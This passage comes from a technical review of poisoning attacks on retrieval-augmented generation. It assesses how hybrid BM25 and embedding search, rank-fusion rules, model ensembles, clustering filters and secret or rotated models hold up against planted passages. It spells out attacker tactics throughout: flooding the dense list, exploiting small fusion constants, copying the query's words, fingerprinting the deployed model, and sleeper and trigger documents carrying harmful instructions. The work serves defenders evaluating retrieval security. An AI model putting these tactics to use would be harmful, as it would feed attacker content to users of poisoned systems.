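A genuine passage that appears in only one list scores at most 1/61, so it can at best tie with the poisoned passage. RRF keeps the poisoned passage out of the top k only if at least k genuine passages appear in both lists and rank well enough there to outscore it.

Real lists can differ a lot. *ReasonIR* (2025), the paper that introduced the embedding model of that name, compared the model's top 100 with BM25's on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match to documents. The lists overlapped by 28.2% on average, ranging from 12.5% to 42.5% across the benchmark's 12 parts. Even the lowest figure leaves about 12 shared passages, which is probably enough to keep a passage that tops only one list out of a top 5, but would be less reliable for a top 10 or 20.

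That calculation assumes the system merges the top 100 results from each list. By default, OpenSearch cuts each list to the number of results the user asked for before it merges them. Suppose the user asks for five results, the index is not split into shards, and the poisoned passage is first in the dense list. Only four places in that list remain for genuine passages, so at most four can appear in both lists. Ties aside, the poisoned passage always gets into the top 5.

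OpenSearch's documentation has a harmless example of the same effect. In a search for "running shoes", one product appears in both lists and comes first in the merged results. When the search is limited to one result, each list shrinks to one product, and first place goes to a different product that only the keyword list contributed. A separate setting makes the search merge more results than it returns.

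An attacker can also reduce the overlap between the two lists by planting more passages. If 100 poisoned passages fill a 100-place dense list, no genuine passage can appear in both lists. RRF then alternates between the best keyword results and the poisoned passages, which take about half of the top k. With OpenSearch's default setting and five results, five poisoned passages are enough to fill the dense list.

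A small constant also favors the attacker. If a system replaces 60 with c, a genuine passage must rank c + 1 or better in both lists to beat a poisoned passage that ranks first in only one. Microsoft gives 60 as an example value for its search service. Qdrant uses 2 by default and counts ranks from zero. With these settings, at most three genuine passages can outrank the poisoned one, however long the lists are, so it always reaches the top 5.

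Tuning for search quality can create the same problem. Bruch and colleagues tuned RRF on collections that their embedding model had been trained on, and arrived at constants of 10 for BM25 and 4 for the dense list. These values improved quality on those collections, but they also guarantee a top 5 place to a poisoned passage that is first in the dense list, because at most four genuine passages can outrank it.

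### Adding a third list

Adding a third ranking makes it less useful for an attacker to get the poisoned passage ranked first in only one list. The poisoned passage still scores 1/61, but a genuine passage can now get points from three lists. The genuine passage outscores the poisoned one if it ranks 122nd or better in all three, or 61st or better in any two.

If the attacker gets the poisoned passage to first place in two of the three lists, it scores 2/61. A genuine passage with the same rank in all three lists beats it only if that rank is 31st or better. A genuine passage that appears in only two lists cannot beat it.

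If the fusion rule averages normalized scores from three retrievers with equal weight, a poisoned passage that scores 1 with one retriever and 0 with the others averages 0.33. If it scores 1 with two of them, it averages 0.67. A third retriever therefore helps most when a poisoned passage that scores high with one retriever is unlikely to score high with another, which may not be true of related embedding models.

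*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a related case in software that merges results from several memory stores for an AI agent. Two of the three stores were uncompromised, and the third returned planted items at the top of its list. Across 20 queries, RRF and an equal-weight sum let no planted items into the top 5. Taking each item's highest score from any store let planted items fill 80% of the top-5 places.

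This was an easy test for RRF because the honest stores always ranked the right answers first, and with only 50 memories in the whole collection, their lists were likely to share other items too. The sum's perfect result also depends on the malicious store reporting moderate scores. The software added raw scores, so a large enough score would have won.

### Rules that accept any list's winner, and the median

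Some systems reserve places in the prompt for each retriever or pass on everything that any retriever returns. LlamaIndex's *Qdrant Hybrid Search*, a guide for a RAG toolkit, describes a setting that takes five passages from each of two retrievers, for a total of ten. An attacker then only has to get a passage into one retriever's top results. Exposure is at least as high as with the more vulnerable retriever alone, and it can be higher, because a keyword-stuffed passage that the embedding model would have ranked too low can get in through BM25. Each additional retriever gives the attacker another way in. RRF behaves almost the same way when its lists share no passages, because it then takes results from each list in turn.

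Fusing by median rank limits the influence of a single captured list. Suppose a poisoned passage ranks 1st in the captured list but 5,000th and 80,000th in the two honest ones. Its median rank is 5,000th, and a higher score in the captured list can't improve it. A genuine passage that ranks 3rd and 8th in the honest lists has a median no worse than 8th, wherever it ranks in the captured list. But if the attacker captures two lists and ranks the poisoned passage 1st in both, its median is 1st.

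*Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) makes the general argument for spam pages and web search engines. A rule that orders each pair of pages the way most engines do will put a spam page below the good pages if fewer than half of the engines rank it above them, but if most do, no way of combining their rankings will help.

They also point out that a rule giving a fixed number of points for each position cannot always follow the majority. RRF is such a rule. If a poisoned passage is first in one of three lists and absent from the other two, RRF places it above a genuine passage that is 130th in all three, even though two of the three lists rank the genuine passage higher.

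Cormack and colleagues suggested that RRF beat a majority-based method in their tests because one or two systems that rank a document highly can lift it over more widely accepted ones. This is useful when only one retriever ranks a good passage highly, since a median rule would discard that passage along with the poisoned ones. A majority rule also needs at least three rankings, so it doesn't help the most common hybrid, which has only BM25 and one embedding model.

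## What happens to embedding-only attacks when BM25 is added?

Adding BM25 stopped an embedding-only attack completely in one experiment, slightly weakened one in another, and made no difference in a third. The first and third experiments come from Thornton's March 2026 study, the source of the claim that hybrid search cuts this kind of attack from 38% to 0%. The second comes from *SilentRetrieval*. Most of the difference between the results is probably due to how many of the query's words the planted text happened to contain and how many genuine documents on the same subject it had to outrank.

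### Fifty attacks on a security forum

Thornton planted documents among 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The search system ranked documents by cosine similarity, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Each attack used two documents, because a single one would have to rank highly for the target query and stay out of the results for ordinary queries, and those goals conflict. The "sleeper" reads mostly like ordinary technical prose and is supposed to link harmless topics to the attack topic. The "trigger" starts the same way, then gives the harmful instructions.

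An optimizer changed up to 15% of the tokens in each document to adjust the document's cosine similarity to chosen texts. It kept the text readable by limiting how improbable the text could be under GPT-2. The procedure did not account for BM25.

Under vector search, both documents reached the top 5 for the target query in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). Thornton then ran the same attacks against a weighted-sum hybrid with the vector weight α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the pair never reached the top 5 together at any weight. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, although 50 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

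According to the study, the optimizer can raise a document's similarity in vector space but cannot choose the words that BM25 rewards, so genuine posts with more of the query's words outrank it. That is plausible for this collection, because a large security forum probably has at least five posts that score well on both measures for a typical security question. But the planted documents did not lack keywords altogether, since the sample trigger printed in the paper contains "bypass" and "enterprise", which are both in the query it targets. If BM25 lowered that document's rank, it was probably because many real posts matched the query better.

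### One document may be enough

The 0% figure counts only attacks in which both documents appeared. Thornton reports exposure only for vector search, where it was 72%, so the study does not show how much hybrid search reduced exposure.

This matters because the trigger contains the harmful instructions. In a separate test, Thornton put the documents directly into the prompts of five language models, with 15 scenarios per model. With both documents present, the attack's success rate ranged from 47% on GPT-5.3 to 93% on Llama 4. With only the sleeper present, no model produced harmful output. The test did not include the trigger alone. If the trigger works without the sleeper, counting only joint appearances misses attacks that would have done harm.

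Counting only the attacks in which both planted documents reach the top 5 can greatly understate exposure. Suppose each document had an independent 20% chance of reaching the top 5 under hybrid search. At least one would appear in 36% of attacks, but both would appear in only 4%, and there would be about a 13% chance of never seeing both together in 50 attacks. Some indirect evidence suggests that the true exposure was lower than in this example. The study also measured how often the planted documents came up for harmless queries. All 50 attacks stayed below its 30% limit under hybrid search, compared with about half under vector search, so BM25 seems to have pushed the documents down for other queries too.

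The sleeper may also have been badly optimized for this test. As printed, its formula rewards similarity to a harmless query and penalizes similarity to the target query and the trigger. If the optimizer used this formula, it pushed the sleeper away from the target query, even though both documents had to appear for that query. The formula may contain a sign error, since the paper elsewhere describes the sleeper as close to the trigger.

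### The attack ran on a substitute model

The weights of text-embedding-3-small are not public, and Thornton optimized the documents on a substitute. Neither the paper nor *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning* (Thornton, 2025), the page that describes the study's code, identifies the substitute. According to that page, the repository leaves out working attack code, which makes the 50 attacks harder for others to repeat.

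If the proxy was a different model from the one in the search system, the 38% is a transfer result, and a better-informed attacker could have started from a higher figure. A small case study in the same paper supports this possibility. Thornton attacked a network security vendor's collection of 156,777 documents, which used a different embedding model. Documents built for other collections failed in all three scenarios, while those optimized on the vendor system's own embedding model ranked first or second in each. The paper gives no hybrid result for this collection. An attacker could also optimize for text-embedding-3-small itself, as *TROPT* did.

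A passage with no BM25 score can score at most α in the hybrid, so even a stronger embedding attack might fail. But many of the 50 attacks may have scored well below that limit, particularly the 28% in which neither document reached the top 5 even under vector search. The experiment therefore shows that BM25 stopped a fairly weak embedding-only attack. A stronger one might have got through at α = 0.7.

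### A collection where BM25 removed nothing

Thornton repeated the test with 25 embedding-only attacks on Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The collection was a sample of 2,000 articles out of 96,561. Both planted documents reached the results in all 25 attacks, both under vector search alone and under hybrid search with BM25 at each of the three weights.

The paper still reports 0% attack success on FEVER because its definition of success includes stealth, which requires the planted documents to appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries. On FEVER, they appeared for 92% to 100% on average. Thornton concludes that "the corpus itself is the defense" here, but that holds only if someone monitors the results and removes documents that appear too often. Without monitoring, a planted document that appears for nearly every query reaches more users, so the FEVER result is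 evidence against relying on hybrid search to keep poisoned passages out.

Thornton attributes the result to vocabulary. The planted documents were about computer security, and security terms are rare in general Wikipedia articles, so the documents stood out for any query that touched on the subject. BM25 should make this worse because it gives rare words the most weight. An attacker who ignores BM25 can still rank first in the keyword search if almost nothing else in the collection covers the topic. The same could happen if a company's document collection has no page on the question the attacker chooses.

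Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide separate evidence that competition from genuine passages matters, although they tested only dense retrieval. They expanded Natural Questions with many more passages that contain the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for retrieving texts planted by AGGD, a gradient-based attack, fell from 0.78 on the original collection to 0.07 on the largest version. If BM25 works by helping genuine passages outrank planted ones, it can help only when the collection contains relevant genuine passages.

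### Keywords added by hand and by optimization

The first version of Thornton's study, published in December 2025, already tested attackers who know about BM25 and add keywords to their documents. The test covered five keyword densities, from 1% to 15% of the document's tokens, at each of five hybrid weights. The pair never appeared together in any of these 25 settings. A reader could reasonably have concluded that hybrid search also stops attackers who know about it.

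The March 2026 version added a joint attack that optimizes for both cosine similarity and overlap with the query's keywords. Both documents reached the results in all 25 trials at every weight. Of these attacks, 20% also passed the stealth test at α = 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3.

Adding keywords by hand always failed, while optimizing for them always worked, and the reason is unclear. The choice of words may explain part of the difference. Besides the query's own keywords, Thornton tried distinctive terms, general attack vocabulary and words drawn at random from the collection, and a word that is not in the query does not raise a document's BM25 score. Inserting words into a finished document could also have lowered its embedding similarity. In the joint attack, the documents contained all of the query's keywords and still had cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.84. Even so, the complete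 failure in all 25 settings is surprising, because Sung and colleagues got documents into a hybrid top 10 for most queries just by including the query's text.

Another likely reason is the size of the collection. The joint attack was tested on a sample of 2,000 Security Stack Exchange posts instead of all 67,941, or about one genuine post in 34. If 100 genuine posts outrank both planted documents in the full collection, a random sample would contain about three of them, which leaves room for both planted documents in a top 5. The same attack could therefore fail clearly on the full forum and succeed every time on the sample.

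### Does hybrid search still raise the bar?

Thornton says it does, comparing a 38% success rate against vector search with 20–44% for the joint attack against hybrid search. But the 38% counts all attacks in which both documents appeared, while the 20–44% counts only those that also passed the stealth test. The table gives the results on the same measures.

| | Embedding-only attack, vector search | Embedding-only attack, hybrid search | Joint attack, hybrid search |
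|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 67,941 posts | 67,941 posts | 2,000 posts |
| At least one document retrieved | 72% | Not reported | 100% |
| Both documents retrieved | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Both retrieved, and stealthy | 6% | 0% | 20–44% |

The joint attack did better against hybrid search than the embedding-only attack did against vector search, which is the opposite of what the paper's comparison suggests. The joint attack had a joint retrieval rate of 100% and an overall success rate between 20% and 44%, compared with 38% and 6% for the embedding-only attack.

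The collection changed along with the attack, so this result does not show that hybrid search makes a system easier to attack. Running the joint attack against vector search alone and the embedding-only attack against hybrid search, both on the 2,000-post sample, would help separate the effects, but Thornton reports neither run. The paper's table of joint results uses embedding-only figures from the full forum as its baseline. That comparison calls for caution because, in the FEVER experiment, the embedding-only attack got both documents retrieved every time on a sample of the same size, even with BM25.

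The 50-attack experiment does support the narrower claim that, on a large collection with plenty of genuine material about the query, adding BM25 may stop an attacker who ignores keywords and would have succeeded against vector search alone. To get past BM25, the attacker has to know or guess that the system uses it, which is a small obstacle.

The study's advice on weights also has little support in its own results. Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, which gives BM25 at least half the weight. Embedding-only attacks scored 0% at all three weights, so those results give no reason to prefer a low α. The joint attack had its highest overall success at 0.3 and its lowest at 0.7, which, if anything, would favor a higher α. The December 2025 version already contained the recommendation, and the later version kept it after adding the joint attack.

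The joint results are not a good argument for a high α either. Both documents were retrieved every time at all three weights, so only stealth changed, not exposure. The documents came up for fewer harmless queries when BM25 had more weight, presumably because those queries used different words. The difference between 44% and 20% is only 11 attacks against 5 out of 25, which could be chance. Thornton also did not measure how the weights affect ordinary search quality, so the study cannot show what a defender would lose by following the advice.

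### A second test found a much smaller effect

*SilentRetrieval* includes the other direct test. Its standard attack optimizes for similarity on Contriever and ignores keywords. The test used 3,452 queries from Natural Questions, far more than Thornton's, and 361,000 passages. It also measures exposure directly because each query has only one planted document.

| Search method | Planted document in the top 5 | Planted document in the top 10 | Attacker's answer given |
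|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever only | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| BM25 and Contriever | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Contriever, then a reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| BM25 and Contriever, then a reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Adding BM25 lowered exposure by 8.7 percentage points in the top 5 and by 5.4 points in the top 10. With this many queries the reduction is probably real, but more than two-thirds of queries still had the planted document in the top 5. Adding a small reranker alone lowered exposure more than adding BM25 alone, and adding both lowered it the most.

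BM25 most likely helped so little because each planted document is an altered copy of the passage that already ranked first, with a false claim added. The copy probably keeps enough of the query's words to score well on BM25 even if the attacker doesn't try to match them.

When *SilentRetrieval* added a false claim to the top-ranked passage without optimizing the text, the result reached Contriever's top 10 for 38.2% of queries, compared with 84.6% after optimization. Adding BM25 reduced that 46-point gain by 5.4 points. The comparison is rough because there is no hybrid figure for the unoptimized documents, but it suggests that most of the gain from optimizing against one embedding model can remain after BM25 is added, when the text is already on topic.

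The studies' different definitions of success could explain some of the gap between a fall to 0% and a fall of a few points. Thornton required two documents to appear together, which is harder than getting one retrieved. The attacker in *SilentRetrieval* also had the weights of the system's embedding model, while Thornton's attacks relied on a proxy. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

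### Few other tests bear on the question

These two papers appear to be the only published direct tests of embedding-only attacks against BM25 combined with dense retrieval. The large 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 13 attacks and seven defenses, but its three retrievers (two versions of Contriever, and ANCE) are all dense. Zhang and colleagues report that "hybrid defenses" did best, a finding Thornton cites. They use the term for TrustRAG, which filters suspicious texts and changes how the system uses the rest, but doesn't involve BM25. They mention hybrid retrieval only as an idea for future defenses.

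*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared a hybrid with BM25 and dense retrieval separately, on questions about Chinese news. People and language models wrote the attack texts, without optimizing them for an embedding model. The hybrid was better than either retriever alone at resisting attacks that flood the results with repetitive passages containing only part of the answer. It had no consistent advantage against the other three types of attack, and the hybrid with a reranker was more vulnerable to passages that contradict the correct one.

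Two studies tested BM25 on its own. In *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), false passages almost never changed the system's answers when BM25 did the retrieval. Attack success was 0% with up to 20% of the collection poisoned, and 1.1% at 30%. The false passages were language-model rewrites of genuine ones that kept the keywords. Attack success was measured from the system's answers, so it does not show how often BM25 returned a poisoned passage. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, attacks were somewhat more effective under dense retrieval than under BM25 across 55 queries, but nearly all of the difference came from one attack, which reached the top 5 about 20 percentage points more often with dense retrieval.

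None of these studies tested a hybrid against the universal nonsense passages that Zhong and colleagues introduced. BM25 should help most against those passages, but the evidence for this comes from results for each retriever separately.

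## Do several embedding models together resist better than one?

Combining embedding models should keep out passages that exploit one model's quirks, but it should do much less against passages that most models would rank highly. No published study appears to have measured exposure when a system fuses the rankings of two or more embedding models, so the case for that design depends on tests of whether attacks on one model also work on others. There is more direct evidence on a design in which a second model checks what the first retrieved. A system can also use one model at a time and pick it at random or keep its identity secret.

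### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a system admits a passage only if two models both rank it in their top 10. Exposure then depends on how often a poisoned passage that reaches one model's top 10 also reaches the other's. The table uses invented numbers. Each model alone ranks the poisoned passage in its top 10 for 20% of queries. In the "half shared" column, every model does so on the same 10% of queries, perhaps because the passage contains the query's words, and the models' other failures are independent.

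| Rule for admitting the passage | Independent failures | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, top 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two models | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Any of three | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |

If the models fail independently, requiring three to agree almost eliminates exposure. If half their failures are shared, exposure never falls below 10%, however many models the defender adds. Two such models reduce exposure as much as 1.4 independent ones would, and a third adds almost nothing. Common fusion rules don't require all the models to agree. A median rule behaves roughly like the "at least two of three" row, and a union rule like the last row, where extra models increase exposure.

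Measured transfer rates suggest how often different embedding models fail on the same poisoned passages. Li and colleagues found transfer below 1% for universal nonsense passages, so requiring two models to agree would exclude nearly all of them. The fluent documents in *SilentRetrieval* reached the top 10 for 84.6% of queries on Contriever and for 64.7% on average on unseen retrievers. If both figures describe the same queries, requiring Contriever and a typical unseen retriever to agree would still leave between 49% and 65% of queries exposed.

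Some passages fool several embedding models without any optimization. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested five models from three families on web-search queries. They put the query three times at the start of an unrelated passage, and the passage reached the top 5 for 34% to 47% of queries, depending on the model. With random words in place of the real passage, the range was 53% to 75%. The same simple edit worked on all five models, but these rates don't show whether the models failed on the same queries.

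In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) optimized search queries to retrieve a chosen passage on one embedding model and no other. At first the queries often worked on several models, because the optimizer picked words from the chosen passage or words close to them in meaning. When the researchers banned those words, the queries became specific to the intended model. Queries aimed at Harry Potter then returned an average of 90.4 Harry Potter passages in the top 100 on that model, and 3.8 on other models. The experiment altered queries instead of planted passages, but it supports the view that attacks using relevant words transfer between models, while those exploiting one model's quirks mostly do not.

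### Why related models may count as fewer

Models from one family often share a base network, training data or both, so they tend to place the same texts near each other. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared embedding models directly and found clusters of similar models, some within a family and some across families. A passage that lands near a query in one model's space is more likely to land near it in a similar model's space. This fits the transfer that Ben-Tov and Sharif found within families, although Li and colleagues found almost none for nonsense passages. Three related models may therefore protect only as well as one or two independent ones, but nobody seems to have measured how much protection is lost.

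Embedding models from different developers aren't necessarily independent, since many developers train on the same public data. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that the closest match to OpenAI's embedding models was a Mistral-based model from another developer.

Even models with similar embeddings often had little overlap in their top 10 passages. Low overlap can hurt a fused system. If a poisoned passage ranks first in only one list, the genuine passages that outrank it under reciprocal rank fusion are mostly those that appear in both lists. A defender wants models that retrieve the same genuine passages but not the same poisoned ones, and overlap on ordinary queries measures only the first property.

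### Learned sparse and multi-vector retrievers

A defender could also add a retriever that scores text differently, such as SPLADE, a learned sparse retriever. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that SPLADE uses a language model to give each text a weight for every word in a vocabulary, with most weights at zero. Words related to those in the text also get weight, so a query containing "car" can match a document that says "automobile".

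No published work seems to have tested SPLADE under poisoning, alone or in an ensemble. Judging by its design, it should, like BM25, give low scores to text unrelated to the query's vocabulary. But a passage with none of the query's words can still score above zero, so SPLADE lacks BM25's strict cutoff. It is also a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradients.

ColBERT is a multi-vector retriever, which keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. *ColBERTv2* (2021) gives the score of a passage d for a query q as

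$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le M} Q_i\cdot D_j$$

where Q₁ to Q_N are the vectors of the query's tokens and D₁ to D_M those of the passage's. Each query token finds its best match in the passage, and the score adds up those matches. Because the matches are cosine similarities, no token can contribute more than 1. An attacker can't win with one very long vector or one perfect match, and must find something in the passage to match each part of the query. Including the query's own words is an obvious way to do that, so ColBERT probably shares some of BM25's failures.

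When Zhong and colleagues attacked ColBERT on its own, 50 long passages succeeded for 20.1% of test queries from Natural Questions. In the transfer tests, Li and Lupart nearly always found it easier to fool than DPR. ColBERT's different architecture therefore doesn't make it a robust second member of an ensemble, and no study seems to have measured what it adds to a fused ranking under attack.

### A second model that checks the first

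Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested the most developed version of second-model checking. In their system, Contriever retrieves 50 passages. A small model with a different architecture, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then re-embeds them, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into three clusters. The system keeps only the majority cluster, or all the passages if there is no clear majority.

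An overlap filter then discards passages whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the query. A third filter uses a language model to check whether a passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. By default, it runs only when the first two filters disagree.

The tests used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five poisoned passages per question. Each passage had an opening meant to get it retrieved, followed by a false claim meant to change the answer. In the black-box attack, the opening repeated the question, sometimes lightly reworded. In the white-box attack, HotFlip optimized the opening for Contriever.

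The system cut black-box attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. These figures count answers, not exposure. Results on Natural Questions with different filters switched on show how little of the black-box gain came from the second model:

| Filters in use | Black-box attack success | White-box attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
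| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% |
| Language-model check | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and language-model check | 11% | 27.8% |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% |

The overlap filter alone did almost as well as the best combination against the black-box attack, because repeated questions are easy to spot. Clustering mattered more against the white-box attack, but with clustering alone, the system still gave the attacker's answer to 57% of questions.

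Bin Munir and colleagues also tested whether the judge has to be a different model from the retriever. They replaced MiniLM with Contriever, so that one model both retrieved and checked the passages. Attack success was 32% with MiniLM and 33% with Contriever on Natural Questions, and 44% and 53% on HotpotQA. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they report that this did not support their own reasoning.

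However, this result is weaker evidence about model diversity than it seems. The passages used in the swap opened with a paraphrase of the question and were not optimized for Contriever, so they exploited no Contriever-specific quirks that a second model could expose. Repeating the swap against the white-box attack would be informative, but the paper reports no such run.

The clustering step also makes poor use of the second model, MiniLM. It uses MiniLM to compare the retrieved passages with one another, but not with the query. Low transfer implies that an optimized passage should score as less relevant to the query under the second model. Scoring the 50 passages against the query with a second embedding model would use this difference, but that appears untested.

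A reranker comes closest because it scores each passage against the query. In *SilentRetrieval*, a reranker cut top-10 exposure by roughly 11 points, but an attack adapted to it recovered 6.2 of those points.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) uses the retriever's gradients to find the words that contribute most to a passage's score. It then hides those words and uses a masked language model (one trained to fill in missing words) to estimate how likely they are. With ColBERTv2 as the retriever, the method filtered out 95.7% of PoisonedRAG's passages and all of those from two other attacks. The masked language model measures how natural the wording is, so the method doesn't depend on two embedding models disagreeing.

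### An attacker who knows about the check

Bin Munir and colleagues ran several adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows how the system works. In the largest, the attacker paraphrases the question instead of repeating it. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five poisoned passages still reached the top 50, and the overlap filter then removed almost none of them. With clustering and the overlap filter on, attack success was 32% on Natural Questions, down from 45% with no defense, and 44% on HotpotQA, down from 77%. Running the language-model check on every passage lowered the Natural Questions figure to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

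In a harsher test on 30 questions, the team pinned the poisoned passages to the top of the prompt. With clustering and the overlap filter on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time when the attacker only varied the wording of the false claim, 57% when the attacker paraphrased the question, and 50% when the attacker did both.

The larger test also comes closer to measuring exposure. About 2.5 of the five poisoned passages survived the clustering and overlap filters on both datasets. On Natural Questions, clustering removed about 17 of the 50 passages, including half of the poisoned ones and a third of the genuine ones. Removing a third of the passages at random would have removed a third of each, so clustering was only moderately better than chance at picking out the poisoned passages.

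The team did not test an attacker who knows the judge model and optimizes for its majority cluster, and concedes that clustering would be a single point of failure against one. Some passages get through even without that optimization. Most of the remaining failures on HotpotQA came from passages that imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer. MiniLM grouped these with the genuine passages, and any competent embedding model would probably do the same.

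### When poisoned passages form the majority

Keeping the majority cluster only works if genuine passages are the majority. If 26 of the 50 retrieved passages are poisoned and fall into one cluster, the system keeps them and discards the 24 genuine ones. Fewer poisoned passages may be enough if the genuine ones don't all cluster together. If 20 poisoned passages form one cluster and the 30 genuine ones split evenly into two, the poisoned cluster is the largest. A system that keeps the largest cluster would then keep only poisoned passages, while one that requires more than half would fall back to keeping everything. The paper doesn't define a "clear majority", so either could happen.

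Bin Munir and colleagues argue that raising the share of poisoned passages can't defeat their defense, because its filters don't rely on a majority. On Natural Questions, attack success stayed at 4% with up to 20 poisoned passages per query. But the clustering step does rely on the majority, and the test used only 25 questions, with poisoned passages never making up more than 40% of the retrieved set. If the planted passages repeated the question, as in the main black-box attack, the overlap filter could have caught them without clustering.

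The defense mostly failed when the system retrieved only five passages, with attack success of 85% to 93%, compared with 3% to 4% at ten or more. The paper attributes this to clustering being unreliable with so few passages. A simpler explanation is that the five poisoned passages filled all five places. No filter can recover genuine evidence from a set that contains none, and this system returns the unfiltered passages if its filters reject everything. A filter therefore needs a much larger pool of passages than the few that will go into the prompt.

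*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes two other clustering defenses, which make different assumptions about where poisoned passages end up. TrustRAG splits the passages into two clusters and removes the smaller, while RAGDefender treats the densest cluster as suspect. An attacker who knows the rule can adjust how many passages to plant and how similar to make them. *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes that TrustRAG's clustering fails against mixed attacks, whose passages form no coherent cluster.

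### Keeping the model secret or choosing it at random

If transfer is low, an attacker has to know which embedding model to target. Garra and colleagues showed that an attacker can often identify the model just by using the system, even if the defender keeps it secret. They deployed 53 embedding models in turn. The attacker had access to 19 candidates and had to name the deployed model or say that none matched. The attacker was right every time when the system displayed its full ranking, and 94.3% of the time when it showed only an unordered top 3. With only the language model's answers, the attacker was right 92.5% of the time after 190 queries. Against OpenWebUI, a popular RAG application, with query rewriting and a reranker switched on, the figure was 83.0%.

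These figures include correct "none of these" answers, which made up 34 of the 53 cases and don't identify a target for the attacker. Some of the mistakes would hardly matter to an attacker, though. One was mistaking a model for its next version, and passages built for one might well work on the other.

In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 13 models and an attacker who sees the retrieved documents but not their order. A few ordinary questions usually identified the model, and a reranker didn't prevent it. Withholding documents below a similarity threshold of 0.6 cut the number of test questions that could each identify the model alone from 1,249 to 194. But an attacker needs only one such question, and the same threshold almost destroyed retrieval for one of the models.

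Keeping an embedding model's weights secret gives little more protection than keeping its name secret. The attack in *TROPT* succeeded 72% to 76% of the time on both an open model and OpenAI's closed one.

Garra and colleagues did not test hybrid systems, and neither study covers an ensemble. Fusion would make it harder to identify the embedding models because the results would not match any single candidate. But an attacker who can see the retrieved passages can simulate combinations offline. Nineteen candidates make only 171 pairs, so the unknown fusion weights might be the larger obstacle.

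Picking a model at random for each query would make the attacker's result less predictable. Suppose a system has four models, and a passage reaches the top 10 for 80% of queries on the model it targets and for 4% on each of the others. Random choice lowers the 80% to 23%. An attacker who plants one passage for each model gets back to at least 80%, because every model then has a passage built for it. Random choice therefore makes the attacker plant more passages but doesn't block any of them. Requiring several models to agree would be stronger against the same four passages. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest rotating the judge model or using several judges, but tested neither.

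### Replacing a fragile model

The choice of model can matter more than the number of models. In white-box tests by Li and colleagues, universal passages exposed nearly all Natural Questions queries on Contriever, but few on Qwen3 and none on GTE. Replacing Contriever with Qwen3 or GTE would stop most of that attack without an ensemble. Ben-Tov and Sharif call Contriever unusually susceptible and warn that it doesn't represent other models. Since both *SilentRetrieval* and TRIS used it as the main retriever, their results may overstate how much a second model helps when the first is more resistant.

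A more robust model helps less when the attack targets fewer queries. The single-query attacks by Ben-Tov and Sharif and by Chang and colleagues worked well against every model they targeted directly. Tamber and Lin found that larger or more effective models were generally no more robust to inserted text. A model that resists HotFlip may just be hard for HotFlip to optimize against, so a defender should test a replacement model with several kinds of attack.

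Further training can also make a model more resistant. Kumar and colleagues trained a dense retriever on adversarial examples and tested it with 10% of the collection poisoned. Attack success fell from 10.1% to 7.2%, and the share of relevant passages found in the top 5 rose from 25.9% to 31.9%. Each condition had at most 190 questions open to attack, so the drop in attack success is about six questions at most and could be due to chance.

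Replacement and combination can work together, but the result depends on which model the system starts with. Adding a resistant model to a vulnerable one gives genuine passages another source of points. But a system that already uses the resistant model can become more exposed if it adds the vulnerable one, because the attacker then has an easier list to top. This can happen when the combining rule adds up points across lists or accepts the top passage from any list.

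## Can plainly written text win both the keyword and the embedding ranking?

A plainly written passage can rank high on both BM25 and an embedding model if it repeats the user's question, or even a few of its words. An attacker can write one without access to either. In tests by Sung and colleagues, such passages reached a hybrid retriever's top 10 for every query in one collection and for 91% of queries in another. Filters can remove passages that copy the question closely, but a passage may need only some of the question's words to rank well.

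### What a copied question does to a BM25 score

A user asks, "What team did the recipient of the 2007 Brownlow Medal play for?" (The medal is an Australian football award.) If the system ignores common words such as "what" and "the", six words are left to match. The collection holds a million passages averaging 100 words. The 50-word planted passage consists of the question followed by a false claim that repeats none of the six words. The genuine passage is a 150-word biography of the winner. The collection size and passage lengths are invented for this example.

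| Word | Passages containing it | Weight (IDF) | Times in planted passage | Times in genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownlow | 100 | 9.21 | 1 | 2 |
| recipient | 5,000 | 5.30 | 1 | 0 |
| medal | 10,000 | 4.61 | 1 | 2 |
| team | 50,000 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 2007 | 50,000 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |
| play | 50,000 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |

With the usual constants, one occurrence in a 50-word passage multiplies a word's weight by 1.29. The six weights add up to 28.1, so the planted passage scores

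$$28.1\times 1.29\approx 36.3$$

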